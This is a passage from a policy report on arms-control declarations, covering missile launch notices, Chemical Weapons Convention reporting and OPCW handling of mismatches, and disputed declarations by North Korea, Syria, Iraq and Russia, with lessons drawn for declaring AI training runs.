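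Compliance with the Code has been patchy. The United States held back its notices while it waited for the joint plans with Russia. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, citing American non-compliance among other complaints. In 2010 the United States began encouraging Russia to resume. The American centre sent 46 messages under the Code in 2017 and received none, but in 2022 it sent 114 and received 66. Members keep the contents of the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they cover every launch.

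### India, Pakistan and the missile that nobody announced

India and Pakistan share a long border, and a missile can cross it within minutes of launch. Their 2005 agreement requires at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day launch window. Unlike the US–Soviet agreement, it also restricts the tests themselves. Launch sites and flight paths must be at least 40 kilometres from the border, and missiles must land at least 75 kilometres from it.

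The agreement excludes cruise missiles, air-defence missiles and missiles launched from submerged submarines. It also allows several launches within one window, and Alberque and colleagues point out that this can raise fears that a test might hide a surprise attack. Both countries have complained about launches that the other should have announced.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. Alberque and colleagues mention the episode alongside the agreement's compliance problems, but it did not breach the agreement, which covers only ballistic missiles. The BrahMos is a cruise missile, and no agreement on planned tests could have required advance notice of an accident. India's worse failure was that it did not use its hotlines to alert Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only about 48 hours later.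 Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that the launch was a deliberate provocation or test. A prompt call might not have persuaded them otherwise, but the two-day delay made their suspicion much easier to defend.

Russia and China signed an agreement in 2009 to notify each other of missile launches. Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, and Zhukov could only presume that its message formats resemble the US–Russian ones. They suggest that Russia and China explain the system to the other recognised nuclear powers as a possible model.

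### China's notice in July 2026

China has no agreement with the United States to give advance notice of missile launches. But in September 2024, when it test-fired an ICBM into the Pacific for the first time since 1980, it notified several governments beforehand, including the US government. Alberque and colleagues took the notification as a hopeful sign.

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched a missile into the South Pacific, again after China had notified some other governments. This time the US State Department complained about the notice itself, saying it had come only hours ahead and lacked key details (Frontado, 2026, *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*). On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches. They called tests without sufficient notice and detail dangerous,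 and pointed out that 145 countries take part in the Hague Code (Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*).

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied the same day. According to China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026), the American representative had charged that China gave at most two hours' notice and did not tell all the countries concerned. In that account, Li did not dispute the two-hour figure. He said that China was not a member of the Hague Code and had given notice as a gesture of goodwill, which others should not hold "hostage to geopolitical calculations". *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026), a Global Times editorial on People's Daily Online, cited unnamed analysts who saw the demand for longer notice as an attempt to probe China's nuclear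 secrets.

China and its critics both had a case. A two-hour warning leaves little time to inform radar crews, let alone fishing boats, and 24 hours is a well-established standard. But China had never accepted that standard and was not obliged to send any warning. In published complaints, critics objected to the short notice, the missing details and the test itself, but did not allege that anyone had mistaken the missile for an attack. The notice may therefore have helped prevent a false alarm.

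Early notice also gives other governments time to object. When China told Japan about the launch, Tokyo urged it to reconsider, according to MarineLink's *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test* (2026), a Reuters report. A government that expects protests therefore has a reason to announce its plans late. The 1988 agreement avoids much of this trouble because both sides accepted the 24 hours' notice and the three facts beforehand, so neither can present a proper notice as a favour or call it inadequate.

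### Compliance after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, but the 1988 agreement does not depend on it. Russia says it kept sending launch notices after it suspended New START in February 2023. In August 2026 its foreign ministry dismissed the 41-country statement but said that Russia still exchanges launch notices with the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) by the Russian state broadcaster RT.

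Most compliance data are confidential, so Alberque and colleagues infer that compliance has continued partly from the lack of accusations. That is fairly strong evidence here, though it would be weak in many fields. Each country's satellites can detect the other's launches, and both governments have had plenty of reason to complain about each other since 2022, so if either had caught the other launching an ICBM without notice, it would probably have said so.

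Russia notified the United States before it fired an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Although the launch was an attack on Ukraine, the notice could still keep American officers from thinking the missile was aimed at them, which is the mistake launch notices exist to prevent.

Governments have not relied on notices alone in a crisis. When Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special duty regime" at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the United States postponed an ICBM test instead of going ahead with the usual notice. It evidently thought that even an announced launch was not worth the risk that week.

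### Why the notices lasted, and what a training run lacks

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail because the parties do not share enough security interests. A less generous explanation is that the 1988 agreement survived because it only requires a state to disclose, a day early, facts that the other side's sensors would mostly reveal anyway. Both explanations are probably right. The notices are still useful, because a day's warning helps a radar crew a lot even if the crew learns nothing else.

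Launch declarations are also easy to check because a launch is a single event with a clear beginning, lasts about half an hour, and is visible to the other side. A state that hides a launch or gives a false landing area will almost certainly be found out within minutes. An honest state is unlikely to be accused over small errors, because the four-day period allows for delays and the state chooses the size of the impact area itself. In the earlier formula for false declarations, the chance of catching a liar is therefore close to 1 and the chance of wrongly condemning an honest state is close to 0, which is true of few other subjects of diplomacy.

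A training run has none of these advantages. It may last ninety days, and its start and end are unclear because engineers can pause it, restart it, split it between sites or follow it with months of reinforcement learning. Even if a state announced a start date in good faith, others could still dispute whether the run had begun.

A bigger problem is that satellites can't detect the start of a training run as they detect the heat of a rocket engine. A rival could miss an unannounced run altogether, whereas an unannounced ICBM launch is very hard to miss. Rivals also can't check a notice against the outcome of a run, as they can with a missile's landing point, unless the run's owner releases the finished model.

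The incentives also differ. A state gains little by trying to hide a missile test, because the other side will see it on its screens, but it could gain a great deal by hiding a forbidden training run. An AI notice that copied the 1988 format, whatever facts it contained, would therefore give other states an explanation without the independent check that made the missile notices believable.

Yeltsin had minutes to decide what a rocket was, but officials suspicious of a training run at a data centre usually have weeks. They can ask whether a notice exists and, if it was lost between two ministries, have it sent again.

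## How do chemical industry declarations work, and what happens when they do not match?

A chemical plant poses much the same problem as a data centre, because the same equipment can make both harmless and forbidden things. Some ballpoint-pen inks contain thiodiglycol, which a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step. Factories now make plastics with phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, therefore requires governments to declare what their chemical companies do. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, compares the declarations and inspects some of the sites. Every year its staff, the Technical Secretariat, find hundreds of cases in which one country's exports do not match another's imports, but governments almost never make public accusations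 over them.

### Which chemicals and plants a state must declare

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. These "purposes not prohibited" include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against poisons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as rocket fuel. The ban therefore covers newly invented poisons without anyone having to add them to a list. Because inspectors can't see what an owner intends, the declarations describe things they can see, namely quantities, equipment and sales records.

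How much a state must declare depends on the chemical. Schedule 1, the strictest of three lists, covers chemicals with few uses except as weapons, such as sarin and VX, though one of the nitrogen mustards on the list was also among the first chemotherapy drugs. Part VI of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* allows each state no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

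Schedule 2 covers weapon ingredients and some toxic chemicals that have modest commercial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets three thresholds for them, depending on how dangerous the chemical is. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A state must declare sites that produce more than 30 tonnes of one of these chemicals a year, and inspectors may visit those that produce more than 200 tonnes.

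A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals that are not on any of the lists. The products themselves don't raise suspicion, but some of these plants could switch to making more dangerous chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a general declaration threshold of 200 tonnes a year for this class, and a lower one for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in nerve agents and mustard gas. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

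| Class | Example | A state must declare sites above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Any production, except under 100 g a year in a laboratory for research or medicine | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, most sensitive | BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg a year | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, a pesticide too toxic for farms | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
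| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other production facilities | Ordinary organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 thresholds cover processing and consumption as well as production. They apply to activity in any of the previous three years, so a company cannot avoid declaration by pausing for a year. States must declare sites that exceed the declaration threshold even if they fall below the higher threshold for routine inspection. At the end of 2024, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025), states had 457 declarable Schedule 2 sites, of which 229 were large enough for inspection.

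Applying the definitions requires some knowledge of chemistry. The current instructions for national officials, the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), include a flowchart for deciding whether a product is a "discrete organic chemical".

### The declaration year

If a dye factory planned to use 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026, its government had to declare the plan by 1 November 2025, giving the amount, expected dates and purpose. If the factory later added a production run, the government had to declare the extra work at least five days before it began. By 31 March 2027, the government must report how much the factory actually used, imported and exported during 2026.

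The same dates apply to Schedule 3. The Schedule 1 forecast is due 90 days before the year begins, a month earlier than the others. States file no forecast for other production facilities, only a yearly update to the list of sites.

A forecast can turn out wrong without anyone lying. The five-day rule covers work that a factory adds to its plan, but the Verification Annex has no matching rule for a factory that does less than its government had forecast. The 1988 launch agreement also doesn't require notice when a planned launch never takes place.

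Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals between countries need separate notice. The sending and receiving governments must each notify the secretariat at least 30 days beforehand. The members relaxed this rule in 1999 for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in medical tests. For 5 milligrams or less, governments may now give notice as late as the time of transfer.

Many governments miss the yearly deadline. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 72 states filed their reports for 2025 on time, including six that had nothing to declare. For 2024, 21 states with something to declare were late. Belgium filed one day after the deadline and Kuwait almost a year after it. Filing on time is evidently a poor guide to whether a state obeys the chemical weapons ban. Russia, which several governments accuse of using nerve agents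 against its critics, filed nearly three weeks early.

More states used to file late. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counts 48 states filing late for 2003, 8 for 2018 and 20 for 2023. Half of the 20 were late by about a month or less. The secretariat responds with reminders, training and offers of help. When eight states that had declared activity for 2022 sent nothing for 2023, it asked whether they still had anything to declare. Such a mild response to a missing declaration is sensible because so many innocent states file late.

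### How inspectors test a declaration

At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors check that there are no Schedule 1 chemicals, that the quantities match the declaration, and that nobody is diverting material to weapons. The secretariat chooses sites so that owners cannot predict when an inspection will come. It gives at least 48 hours' notice, and the team may stay up to 96 hours. Inspectors can follow the material from the storage tanks through the pipes and reactors to the waste plant, read the records and take samples. For Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities, the notice is 120 hours and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours.

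Much of the work is bookkeeping. Suppose the dye factory began the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 22 and had 7 left at the end. It should have used 20 tonnes, the amount its government declared. If its dye sales accounted for only 17, the inspectors would ask about the other 3. A violator would have to falsify the purchases, the stock or the sales, and keep the false figures consistent with the rest of the accounts.

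The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, when 5,072 sites were large enough to qualify. None ended with a formal "uncertainty" about compliance with the chemical weapons ban, though 11 left issues that needed further attention. After 108 of the inspections, inspectors recommended that the state provide more information in its declarations. Because of incorrect declarations, three teams arrived at plants that did not qualify for inspection.

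This may mean that the industry is innocent or that the inspections are fairly light. Inspectors visited 39 per cent of eligible Schedule 1 facilities but only 3 per cent of the other production facilities, the largest class, and they took samples on just six visits. At that rate, an average plant in the largest class would be inspected about once in 32 years. Even if every visit exposed every lie, the yearly chance of catching a liar there would be 3 per cent, so by the earlier formula the loss from exposure would have to be about 33 times the gain from lying to deter false declarations. DESNZ, the British ministry that deals with these inspections, describes them as a confidence-building measure with a deterrent effect. That effect is plausible for the most dangerous chemicals, but routine visits alone provide very little deterrence for the rest.

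Inspections fell from 241 in 2019 to 82 in 2020 and have not fully recovered. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed an agreement to return to 241 in 2027.

### Who sees the figures

Companies would resist declarations if their competitors could read them. States therefore mark what they submit as restricted, protected or highly protected, depending on how much harm a leak would do, and the secretariat limits access accordingly. By April 2026, states had sent 42 of their 72 declarations for 2025 through a secure electronic channel, according to the OPCW (2026).

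Any member government can see part of a declaration by asking for the list of Schedule 2 sites, which gives their names, addresses, main activities and the chemicals involved. The Verification Annex leaves production capacity and yearly tonnages out of this list. So a rival can learn that the dye factory exists and uses thiodiglycol, but only the secretariat learns how much it uses.

A declaring state can keep even its name secret. One state declared a stockpile of chemical weapons, and the OPCW verified that the stockpile had been destroyed, but the OPCW's annual report still calls the country "a State Party" because its government had its name classed as highly protected. Many observers believe the country is South Korea.

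### Forty tonnes out, twenty-five tonnes in

States also report how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they traded with every other country during the year, so the secretariat has two figures for the same trade. Suppose one country declares exporting 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol to another, which declares importing 25. The 15-tonne gap exceeds the 1-tonne threshold for this chemical, so the secretariat writes to both governments.

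Each government checks its company and customs records and fills in a reply form. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes the usual causes, which the form offers in a drop-down menu. In this case the two governments might find three of them:

| Cause | Tonnes | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A shipment left in December and arrived in January | 8 | No amendment; the secretariat deducts 8 tonnes from the gap in both years |
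| The exporter counted the whole weight of a 10-tonne mixture that was 60 per cent thiodiglycol | 4 | The export figure falls from 40 to 36 |
| A delivery went to a free port, and the importer's officials did not know about it | 3 | The import figure rises from 25 to 28 |

The corrected figures still differ by 8 tonnes because an 8-tonne shipment was at sea on New Year's Eve. Neither government has done anything wrong, and the secretariat can close the case.

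Other mismatches have more mundane causes. Officials type the wrong number, or enter litres as kilograms. A comma in "1,500 tonnes" marks thousands in some countries and decimals in others, so the same entry can mean one and a half tonnes. An exporter may name a country that the goods only passed through. Companies also confuse one chemical with another, more easily when one customs code covers several related chemicals. According to the WTO, the members agreed in 2008 on what "import" means in these declarations, partly because their different interpretations were causing mismatches.

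Two declarations can also differ when both are lawful. The Convention exempts mixtures that contain 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 ingredient, but a state may set a stricter limit. In one of the OPCW's examples, an exporter that counts everything above 10 per cent declares 25.8 tonnes, and an importer that uses the 30 per cent rule declares 21. In another, the totals agree but the computer records three discrepancies, because the exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under a single registry number while the importer lists its two components separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes.

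A government that finds no mistake can choose "not identified" from the menu, which confirms its original figure but leaves the gap unexplained. An older OPCW handbook urges states to answer the secretariat's questions about their declarations within 90 days when no other state is involved. OPCW guidance treats trade mismatches separately because two governments have to compare records.

Mismatches are normal for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals. For 2023, the OPCW counted 807 transfers of these chemicals above the declaration threshold and found discrepancies in 567 of them (70 per cent), involving 89 states. By contrast, of 29 declared transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, both governments had notified and declared 28. Schedule 1 transfers are few and the chemicals are deadly, so officials presumably take more care. But the method must help too, because both governments report each shipment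 separately, a month ahead, instead of adding up a year's trade afterwards.

### When a state suspects a violation

A government that suspects something worse than a record-keeping error can use the procedures in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. It can ask the other state directly, and that state must reply within 10 days and explain how its answer resolves the doubt. It can also go through the Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, and the other state has 10 days to answer.

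If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government that asked can request more information, and the Council may call for a group of experts to examine the evidence. The government can then request a special session of the Council and, if the doubt remains after 60 days, a special session of the full membership. The Council tells all members about any request for clarification, so a government that makes one reveals its suspicion to every other member.

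A deadline for answering does not guarantee a useful answer. In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, an opposition politician, with a nerve agent. Russia soon responded with Article IX questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The procedure gave both sides a formal way to accuse each other but did not settle who had poisoned Navalny.

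The strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' warning before the team arrives, and it has no right to refuse. It may protect secrets unrelated to the Convention, for instance by covering equipment or logging off computers, and it can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. But it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it is complying.

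This power is open to abuse, so Article IX has two safeguards. The Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. After an inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, considers making it pay some of the cost.

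The voting rule favours the accuser, since about ten friendly or undecided governments could prevent a dubious request from being blocked. The nuclear test ban treaty, which is not in force, has the opposite rule, under which an inspection needs 30 approvals from a council of 51. The chemical rule makes it hard for a violator's allies to block an inspection. It also means that a hostile state can probably get at least one unjustified inspection, though the inspectors' report may then embarrass that state.

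Nobody knows how well challenge inspections would work, because no state is publicly known to have requested one since the Convention took effect. The OPCW received no requests in 2024. A state that requests an inspection has to explain the basis for its concern, which may expose its intelligence sources. If the suspect has moved the evidence and the inspectors find nothing, the accuser will have helped a violator clear its name. The suspect may also retaliate with a request of its own.

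### Why the mismatches stay technical

One reason is that a mismatch is very weak evidence. Suppose 2 per cent of transfers involve an illegal diversion, and every diversion causes a mismatch. If 70 per cent of honest transfers also cause one, finding a mismatch raises the chance of a diversion only from 2 to 2.8 per cent. A state that based an accusation on a mismatch would also have to explain the hundreds of similar ones that year, quite possibly including some of its own.

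The way the secretariat handles mismatches seems to matter at least as much as how common they are. One of the 29 Schedule 1 transfers for 2023 had no matching declaration from the sender. Such a gap is rare and concerns the most dangerous chemicals, so it ought to cause more alarm, yet the OPCW reported it in half a sentence and named neither state. Secretariat staff find the gap, write to both governments and publish only totals. In their guidance, they even tell officials to use a code instead of the other country's name in emails. As a result, a rival looking for material for an accusation rarely learns which two countries disagree.

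The two governments also have good reason to cooperate. They are trading partners, and neither can tell from the figures alone which of them made the mistake. Correcting a figure takes little work, because for common errors the reply form itself counts as the amendment. A government can choose any of the listed options without admitting to anything worse than carelessness.

A less flattering explanation is that the stakes are low. A state that wanted chemical weapons could make the ingredients at home, so they would not appear in trade figures, and its enemies would look for better evidence than a customs error. Where the stakes are high, OPCW procedures have not prevented political disputes, as with Syria's declaration of its weapons programme, which the OPCW (2026) was still trying to verify in May 2026.

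Because the system is lenient toward innocent mistakes, it will overlook some deliberate misreporting. The secretariat ignores gaps below 30 tonnes in Schedule 3 trade, so a violator could keep its diversions below that threshold every year. When 70 per cent of transfers fail to match, a real diversion can also go unnoticed among the clerical errors, and better bookkeeping would make it easier to find.

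This model could work fairly well for AI chips, since the exporting and importing countries could each declare the same shipment. It is poorly suited to training runs, which usually only one state would declare. Any discrepancy would be between that state's declaration and a rival's measurements, and the rival would have much less reason than a trading partner to help find an innocent explanation.

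## When have declarations been turned into evidence against the state that made them?

The OPCW settles most mismatches in declared chemical trade by letter, but a few weapons declarations have reached the UN Security Council as evidence against the states that filed them. North Korea's plutonium declaration of 1992 and Syria's chemical weapons declaration of 2013 both left out important things, and the discrepancies pointed to real violations. The United States and Britain used Iraq's declaration of December 2002 to help argue for an invasion, but nobody found the alleged stockpiles afterwards. In 2022 Russia cited a gap in American reports when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme, but no outside body has found evidence of one.

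### North Korea's plutonium did not match its waste

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it gave the agency a list of its nuclear material and installations, including a nearly finished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium there in a single operation in 1990, from an experimental reactor's damaged fuel rods.

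Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left over from separating it. The mix of isotopes in each depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. One plutonium isotope also decays into americium at a known rate, so analysts can estimate when the plutonium was separated. If the declaration was true, both samples had come from the same batch of fuel and should have matched. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that they were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The waste implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared, and the plutonium implied that there was waste inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested several separations instead of one, but they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium came to grams or kilograms.

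A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide. IAEA officials had visited what looked like a one-storey building near the laboratory. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower floor, which had since been hidden by landscaping. Other pictures indicated that North Korea had covered a second site with earth, removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs.

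The IAEA's staff analysed the samples, and its Board of Governors, a council of member states, judged the case. North Korea refused access to both sites, saying that they were military and that the agency had relied on another country's intelligence. In a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated, North Korea also complained that Blix had demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993, only a day after inspectors returned to Vienna and before they had redone their calculations. The timing looks hasty, but the agency had been raising the inconsistencies since the previous summer and had asked in November to go back to the building.

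On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) bases that finding on North Korea's refusal to give access, not on the discrepancy alone. The agency had used the discrepancy as a reason to look further, and North Korea could still have cleared itself by opening two sites.

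North Korea suspended its withdrawal, but in 1996 it was still declining important inspection measures and had not agreed to preserve the information needed to check its 1992 declaration, according to the United Nations (1996). It announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The 2006 test does not show how much plutonium it had in 1992, and inspectors never got the samples that might have settled the question. But the samples they did get are very hard to reconcile with a single separation.

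### Syria kept amending its declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared 41 chemical weapons facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), and foreign ships removed the declared stockpile in 2014.

Inspectors soon found traces of nerve agents in places where Syria had declared none, and Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times over the following years. An honest government may also need to amend a declaration, especially one drawn up in a few weeks during a civil war. But Syria often added facts only after inspectors had found evidence of them, as one would expect from a government that admits no more than it has to.

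The OPCW's technical staff set up a special team to investigate. The OPCW reported that by February 2026 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved 7. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. Syria and its ally Russia rejected the wider case against the government, including findings by UN and OPCW investigators that its forces had used sarin and chlorine.

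The consequences were slow and fairly mild. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before. According to Newsday, the suspension was punishment for Syria's repeated use of toxic gas. By then Syria had spent more than seven years correcting its declaration without losing its vote.

The truth began to emerge after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government has given inspectors unrestricted access to 23 sites, according to Arab News, and more than 10,000 documents, according to Arms Control Today's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that searches of several undeclared locations had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (quoted in Associated Press, 2026). Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction*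 (2026) reports that Syria's list of declared sites has grown to 26, but that information the OPCW has received suggests the old programme may have involved more than 100 others. Some of those may turn out to be empty or irrelevant.

The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in 2026, L'Orient Today reported, and Syria must add the newly found weapons to its declaration. Officials in the new government have good reason to report what they find, because a hidden bomb that would have been evidence of guilt under Assad now counts as evidence of their cooperation.

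### Iraq had no stockpiles to declare

Iraq had lied in earlier declarations. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, it had to declare and destroy its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but until 1995 it denied having made biological weapons. By 2002 few governments were willing to take its word.

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq 30 days to produce a complete declaration of its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, including civilian ones. In paragraph 4 the Council decided that "false statements or omissions" in the declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply" would be a further material breach of its obligations. American and British lawyers argued that a material breach could revive the permission to use force that the Council had given in 1990.

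Paragraph 4 joins a faulty declaration and a failure to cooperate with the word "and", so read literally it requires both, and an omission alone would not be a breach. The US Department of Justice's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) concluded that false statements or omissions would be a breach "by themselves". A United Nations press summary described the paragraph in the same way. The Justice Department dated its opinion 7 December, the day Iraq handed over its declaration and before American officials could have read it. Paragraph 4 also required any breach to be reported to the Council "for assessment", which France, Russia and China took to mean that no single government could decide the matter.

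Iraq's declaration ran to nearly 12,000 pages and stated that the country had no banned weapons. Blix, who by then led the UN's chemical and biological weapons inspectors in Iraq, found little new in it. Iraq had said it used up 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that this material existed, though he could not rule it out.

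One accurate disclosure in the declaration counted against Iraq. Iraq reported that its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown farther than the permitted 150 kilometres in tests. The inspectors ruled the missile illegal, and in March 2003 Iraq began destroying dozens of them.

On 19 December 2002, before the Council had assessed Iraq's declaration, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, said that its omissions were another material breach. The same day his department published a list of them, which included attempts to buy uranium from Niger. In March the IAEA told the Council that the documents behind the Niger claim were forgeries. The declaration had seemed incomplete partly because the Americans were comparing it with bad intelligence.

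The United States, Britain and Spain then proposed a resolution stating that Iraq had submitted a declaration "containing false statements and omissions", according to the text printed by CBS News. They dropped it for lack of support before it came to a vote, and the invasion began on 20 March 2003.

The Iraq Survey Group, a largely American team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme that year. American troops later came across about 5,000 old chemical munitions, but these dated from before 1991 and were in poor condition. The declaration was probably not complete in every detail, but its central claim, that Iraq no longer had stockpiles, was broadly true.

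The strongest evidence that the accusation was a pretext comes from the months before the declaration. According to the leaked minutes of a British government meeting in July 2002, the head of the foreign intelligence service reported after a visit to Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". In early December the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, gave reasoning under which no declaration could have helped Iraq: if it admitted having weapons, the world would know it had lied before, and if it denied having them, the world would know it was lying again.

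But intelligence services in several countries that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons. An American presidential commission found in 2005 that the US agencies had been "dead wrong" but saw no sign that political pressure had changed their analysts' judgments. Iraq had also acted for years as if it were hiding something, partly because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

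Both arguments can be largely right. American leaders probably believed their accusation that Iraq had weapons, though they presented it with far more certainty than the evidence allowed. Their complaint about the declaration was much closer to a pretext, because they seem to have been unwilling to believe any declaration that Iraq could truthfully have made.

### Russia and the laboratories in Ukraine

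The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. It relies on voluntary yearly forms, known as returns, which Puscas found patchy. Only 99 of 184 members filed one in 2022, according to Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*. No official body analyses the returns, and each stays confidential unless the state that filed it publishes it. Ukraine publishes its returns and Russia does not, according to the briefing *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022).

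The Russian accusations concerned a programme that the US Defense Department has run in former Soviet republics since the 1990s. It began by securing Soviet weapons and later helped laboratories store dangerous germs safely and detect outbreaks. The United States signed an agreement with Ukraine's health ministry on such work in 2005. For years, the American embassy had kept details of the programme's projects on its website, and the United States had described its work abroad in papers for the Convention's meetings.

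Russia had been spreading stories about such laboratories for more than a decade. Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, it said it had captured documents that proved a military biological programme, and in June it asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V of the Convention. The only earlier such meeting was in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading an insect pest from an aircraft.

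Gaps in the American returns played a small part in Russia's case. The Russian Federation's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022) complains in one of its 17 paragraphs that the returns leave out programmes outside American territory, and adds that American secrecy only confirms Russia's claims. The rest of the paper relies on captured documents, collections of germs, and an American patent for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes. Two other Russian papers do not mention the returns. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) concentrates on the 2005 agreement and the companies that carried it out, and the Russian Federation's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022) deals mostly with a germ collection in Odessa.

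It isn't clear that the Americans had left out anything they were supposed to report. In November 2022 Russia proposed adding research outside a country's territory to the returns, according to TASS's *Russia suggests adding data on biosecurity outside country to confidence-building measures* (2022), which would make little sense if the returns already covered it. In a briefing slide in *U.S. Military Biological Activities* (2023), the Russian Ministry of Defence still accused both countries of concealing their cooperation in their reports under the Convention.

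The rest of the evidence was not much better. Russia argued that the patent proved somebody had developed the device, but American patent law requires only a description that an expert could follow, not a working machine. The Odessa documents came from an inspection by Ukraine's health ministry, which had criticised the institute for keeping many tubes of the same strains without records of their condition. Russia presented this poor record-keeping as evidence of stockpiling. Russia also gave inconsistent figures for the cholera in the collection, with 422 "storage units" in one paper and 422 strains and 497 storage units in the other.

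Washington replied that Russia's June diplomatic note contained no real questions, only "assertions and mischaracterizations" of public documents (Lentzos, *Biological weapon allegations*). It also said that many of the attached documents were unreadable and promised to answer within 30 days of getting legible copies. Russia refused and, the next day, called for the meeting. The United States also argued that Article X of the Convention encourages this kind of peaceful cooperation (Quinn, 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*). At the meeting in September, the two accused countries answered the charges in joint presentations. Ward (2022), who led the American delegation, complained in *Right of Reply* that Russia was already circulating a draft statement about the outcome on the first day. Ukraine was also accused of destroying germs to hide evidence. It answered, according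 to Zanders, that its scientists had followed the World Health Organization's advice to prevent an accidental release if fighting reached the laboratories.

No independent body judged the case. The members present had to reach a consensus, which required the agreement of both accuser and accused, and the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that they did not reach one. Lentzos worked out where everyone stood from their written statements:

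| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Alleged a violation | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported Russia's questions without alleging a violation | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
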